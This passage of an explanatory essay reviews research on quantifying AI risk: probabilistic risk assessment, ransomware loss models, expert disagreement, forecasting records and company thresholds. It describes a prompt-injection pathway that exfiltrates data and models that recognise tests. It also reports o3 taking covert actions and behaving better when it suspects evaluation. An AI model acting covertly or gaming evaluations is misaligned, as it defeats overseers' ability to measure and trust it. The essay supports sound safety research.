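*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of PRA for general-purpose AI models. A reactor analyst can list pumps and valves and look up their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. The paper instead lists "aspects" of the system in four categories: what it can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could harm. The assessor imagines each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm would become possible. The harm might come from the system's mistakes, from its skill at something dangerous, or from both, as when a model plans well but misjudges the side effects.

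The assessor then traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards and backwards. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessor multiplies the chances of its steps. In a simple case of misuse,

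P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

As in any PRA, errors in the steps multiply, so two estimates that could each be off by a factor of 10 can make the product off by a factor of 100. The assessor places the result in one of nine bands, from more than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. A table combines this band with one of six levels of harm to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

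The evidence for a step can be a test result, a theoretical argument or an expert's judgement. If people hired to attack the system got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that figure as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembled real misuse. For the later steps, in which harm spreads through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect to rely mostly on structured judgement. They acknowledge that validation is very difficult for events that have never happened, and that another team might not get the same result. They think the main benefit is that assessors have to write down their reasoning and assumptions.

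The lowest bands are hard to justify, because even a 1% doubt about the reasoning would dominate the two-part bound. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas an ordinary PRA would add up their probabilities. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario. But 50 separate scenarios, each with a one in 1,000 chance, have a combined probability of about one in 20, and the summary would still show the level for one in 1,000.

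### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers only cyberattacks and estimates the damage in dollars. The project came from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. In each of its nine scenarios, the expected yearly harm is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

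The example they explain most fully is ransomware against small firms. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands money. The first estimates describe a world in which AI gives criminals no significant help:

| Input | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
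| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

This gives 128 successful attacks a year and, with the damage rounded to $0.8 million each, a yearly loss of

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Few of the inputs are direct measurements. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others, assuming 150 for each of the three largest suppliers and 50 for each of five others. They assume that 200 of these affiliates are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves nine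 groups, which they round to ten. They found the evidence on the share that both steal and encrypt data unclear and chose the source that was easiest to use.

The 6.4% is also a product of probabilities, because the attackers have to succeed at each of nine steps that can fail. These include spreading through the network (65% chance of success) and collecting the data (90%).

To add the effect of AI, the researchers use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts imagine an AI that can solve every task up to a given difficulty, then estimate what each input would be if criminals had unrestricted use of that AI.

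Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. Each had to give a best guess, a range and reasons for ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty, or 50 estimates in all. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. A program repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

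No data connect success on these tasks with success at crime, so the whole method depends on the experts' judgement of that connection. The connection is sometimes remote. For example, the estimate of ransom size uses Cybench scores, although Murray and colleagues think ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

### How far the experts agreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert estimated an input at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. When the program combined the human estimates, a minority of very high values pulled the average loss above three quarters of the simulated losses.

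An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but only some did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A narrow range was therefore an unreliable sign that an expert agreed with the others, and an even weaker sign that the expert was right.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only this scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, each a copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different written persona. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total loss predicted by the humans could be more than ten times the increase predicted by the simulated experts.

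Even the simulated experts' estimates covered a wide range. With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, the 90% range for the ransomware scenario ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. With AI that could solve every benchmark task, it ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. All five simulated experts came from one model, so the ranges may not reflect errors the experts shared.

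In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of the time reduced the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to ranges narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones. If the original range has a long tail of high values, removing it lowers the average even when AI has no effect.

Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. As with the chemical plants, errors that affect every scenario equally don't change such a ranking, but errors that differ between scenarios can.

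### What incident records can check

Ransomware attacks, unlike core melts, happen often enough for yearly counts to be informative. If the true average were 128 successful attacks a year and the attacks were independent, the yearly count would usually fall between about 105 and 151. A doubling of the average would be obvious within a year, if someone could identify which attacks belong to the scenario.

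The sources that Murray and colleagues collected allow a rough check of the model's figure of 12.8 successful attacks per affiliate per year. Ransomware gangs claimed about 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025. Divided among 700 affiliates, that is 10 to 14 each per year, close to the model's figure. But the gang LockBit had about 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or only three victims per affiliate per year. The model's figure therefore looks plausible to within a factor of about four.

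Such counts cannot separate the number of attempts from the chance of success. A group that makes 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate has as many victims as one that makes 50 attempts with a 25.6% success rate. Attackers and victims seldom disclose failed attacks, so incident data can test the product of these two inputs much better than either one alone.

Murray and colleagues also compared their model's ransom payments with real ones. In the model, ten groups with 100 criminals in all together collect about $21 million a year. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect about $600 million, which is not far from one estimate of the amount victims paid worldwide in 2024, $813 million. But the number of groups cancels out of this calculation, so the result would be the same even if the estimate of ten groups were wrong by a factor of ten. The check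 also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the estimated harm.

It is harder to tell how much of a change is due to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 experts at a workshop. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether an attacker used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. As AI becomes an ordinary part of hacking, researchers will also lose the AI-free cases they need for comparison.

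The recent rise in attacks shows how a risk model might be tested. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that international records up to the end of August contained many AI misuse incidents and that the number was increasing rapidly. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

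The Japanese rate rose about eightfold or more. Under the simulated experts' most likely values, ransomware attempts against small firms would rise by about 30% with the AI of late 2025, and would slightly more than double with AI that solved both benchmarks. The Japanese reports do not refute the model, because they cover many kinds of breach and nobody has established how many involved AI. But if attempts at this kind of ransomware rose eightfold because of AI, the simulated experts' best guesses would have been much too low. The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, so the number of attempts would be a good thing to check first.

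### Why these failures are harder to predict

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) aim to prove upper limits on the risk from robots and self-driving cars. They can score each situation 1 if it ends in a collision or similar failure and 0 otherwise, and the average score is the failure probability. Nobody can write such a rule for everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues note that one repository of AI risks already has a large number of entries, many of which overlap. Murray and colleagues say that a completely new kind of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs.

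Training can also change a system quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated company network that an AI agent has to take over in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not finish in any of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released by the same company in April, finished in six out of ten. The paper lists the older model's chance of success as below 5%, but ten failures show only that it was below about 26%. Even a thousand failures would have provided little evidence about its successor. Engineers often change a rocket to fix known faults, whereas AI companies train new models to do more, and new abilities can bring new ways to cause harm.

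Copies of an AI model share its faults, and even models from different companies share many errors. A million safe conversations are therefore not a million independent tests of how the model would handle an unfamiliar situation. The inputs to a risk model can also be correlated, but Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat them as independent, usually without good reason. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be correlated.

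Unlike pumps and valves, people also adapt. Murray and colleagues cite the security company Secureworks, which found that ransomware attackers spent an average of 4.5 days inside a network in 2022 but less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought the attackers were hurrying because defenders had become better at noticing them. An estimate of the chance of catching an attacker in time could have been out of date within a year. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond to AI, so their estimates of harm may be too high.

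### Models that recognise a test

Testers of a conventional program assume that it will respond to an input the same way whether the input comes from them or from a user. A language model may notice differences between tests and real use that the testers overlooked. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

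A model may act differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

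Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves once in 1,000 times when it does not recognise a test. The measured failure rate will be one in 100,000. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in real use will be one in 1,000, which is 100 times higher. Running more of the same tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. The same is true of software testing with an oracle that cannot detect a whole class of failures.

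More realistic tests can reduce the problem. The workshop participants welcomed a move toward open-ended evaluations that resemble real conditions, such as tests in simulated company networks. But some opportunities for serious harm are too dangerous to give a model. To test whether a model would sabotage a power grid, for example, testers have to use a simulated grid, and the model may notice that it isn't real.

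### How forecasters have done so far

Where a failure is too rare to count, researchers can at least check how well the people who estimate it predict other things. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), scored the questions that had been settled by then. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI achieved by the summer of 2025:

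| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 500 on the experts' forecasts and one in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because faster general progress made each one more likely. The evidence is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. Across all the settled questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

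These scores are little help in judging the same people's estimates of extinction risk. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. The follow-up found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the early questions and their views on the long-term risk.

Waiting until 2100 will not show which estimate is right either. The lower estimate implies a 99.6% chance that AI does not cause extinction by then, and the higher one implies 97%, so humanity's survival would be only slight evidence for the lower one. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Extinction by 2100 is also a single case, whereas a weather forecaster who gives a 3% chance of rain on 1,000 different days can check whether it rained on about 30 of them.

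An AI takeover would also be a single case, although a failed attempt could provide some evidence beforehand. Forecasters who correctly predict benchmark scores may deserve more trust on how fast AI will improve, which is one part of estimating the probability of a takeover. They have no comparable record on whether a very capable AI would try to take control or whether people could stop it.

### What companies and regulators put in writing

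Aviation regulators state how rarely a catastrophic failure may happen. The main documents on advanced AI set no such limit. The table includes the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues quote:

| Document | What it sets or asks for | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | A threshold at enough help with major attacks to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale" | Implied, but no figure |
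| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A "High" threshold if, for example, a model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | None |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage | No maximum |
| EU Code of Practice | Modelling and estimation of large-scale risks | In numbers or words; no common limit |

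*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all the companies' published frameworks have triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that the frameworks' effectiveness is largely untested. The EU Code calls for "state of the art" methods of assessing risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

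Companies also often state their own conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. Such a statement can be reasonable, but without a number it is hard to say what record of incidents would refute it.

A company can also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the company might argue that its AI model cannot carry out a certain attack. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one false claim can undermine the whole argument and that assessors may define the use too narrowly. Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary, since a risk model can supply probabilities for the argument.

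Anterola and colleagues try to express the cyber thresholds in dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and assume most of the other inputs. They calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. They acknowledge that California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total for many attacks. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number.

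They also propose a threshold that does not depend on these estimates. Extra safeguards would apply once the lower confidence limit on a model's success rate in the 32-step test rose above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but the limit they use is above zero after a single success. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering them in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

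### Whether to use numbers when the evidence is weak

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be numerical even when the numbers are uncertain, because people need to know when they are getting close to one. Murray and colleagues add that a company cannot say how much its safeguards reduce risk without an estimate of that risk. They also want experts to be able to find exactly where they disagree. Their ransomware model allows this because critics can change its inputs, which they cannot do with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". For example, a critic who thinks that 80% of the relevant groups both steal and encrypt data, instead of 40%, can change that input and see the expected loss double.

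But turning a guess into a number does not make it more accurate, and readers may remember the $102 million but not the 200-fold range. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who review a finished model will be drawn toward the figures already in it. A company that wants to release a product also has a motive to choose inputs that keep the total below a limit. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that such incentives could seriously distort an assessment. Even if the inputs are chosen honestly, the total covers only the scenarios that someone thought to model.

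These objections apply most strongly to a single figure for total risk, especially if a regulator uses it to decide whether a company may release a model, and less strongly to figures that can soon be checked against events. Before a release, a company could state how often it expects attackers to get past its safeguards, or how many successful attacks of a certain kind it expects in the next year, with a range for each. A reliable count, kept by the company or an outside body, could then reveal a badly wrong estimate within months. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an assessor can still use a numerical estimate to make an opinion clear and show which assumptions matter most, but a regulator who enforced a limit on that estimate would be relying on the assessor's opinion.
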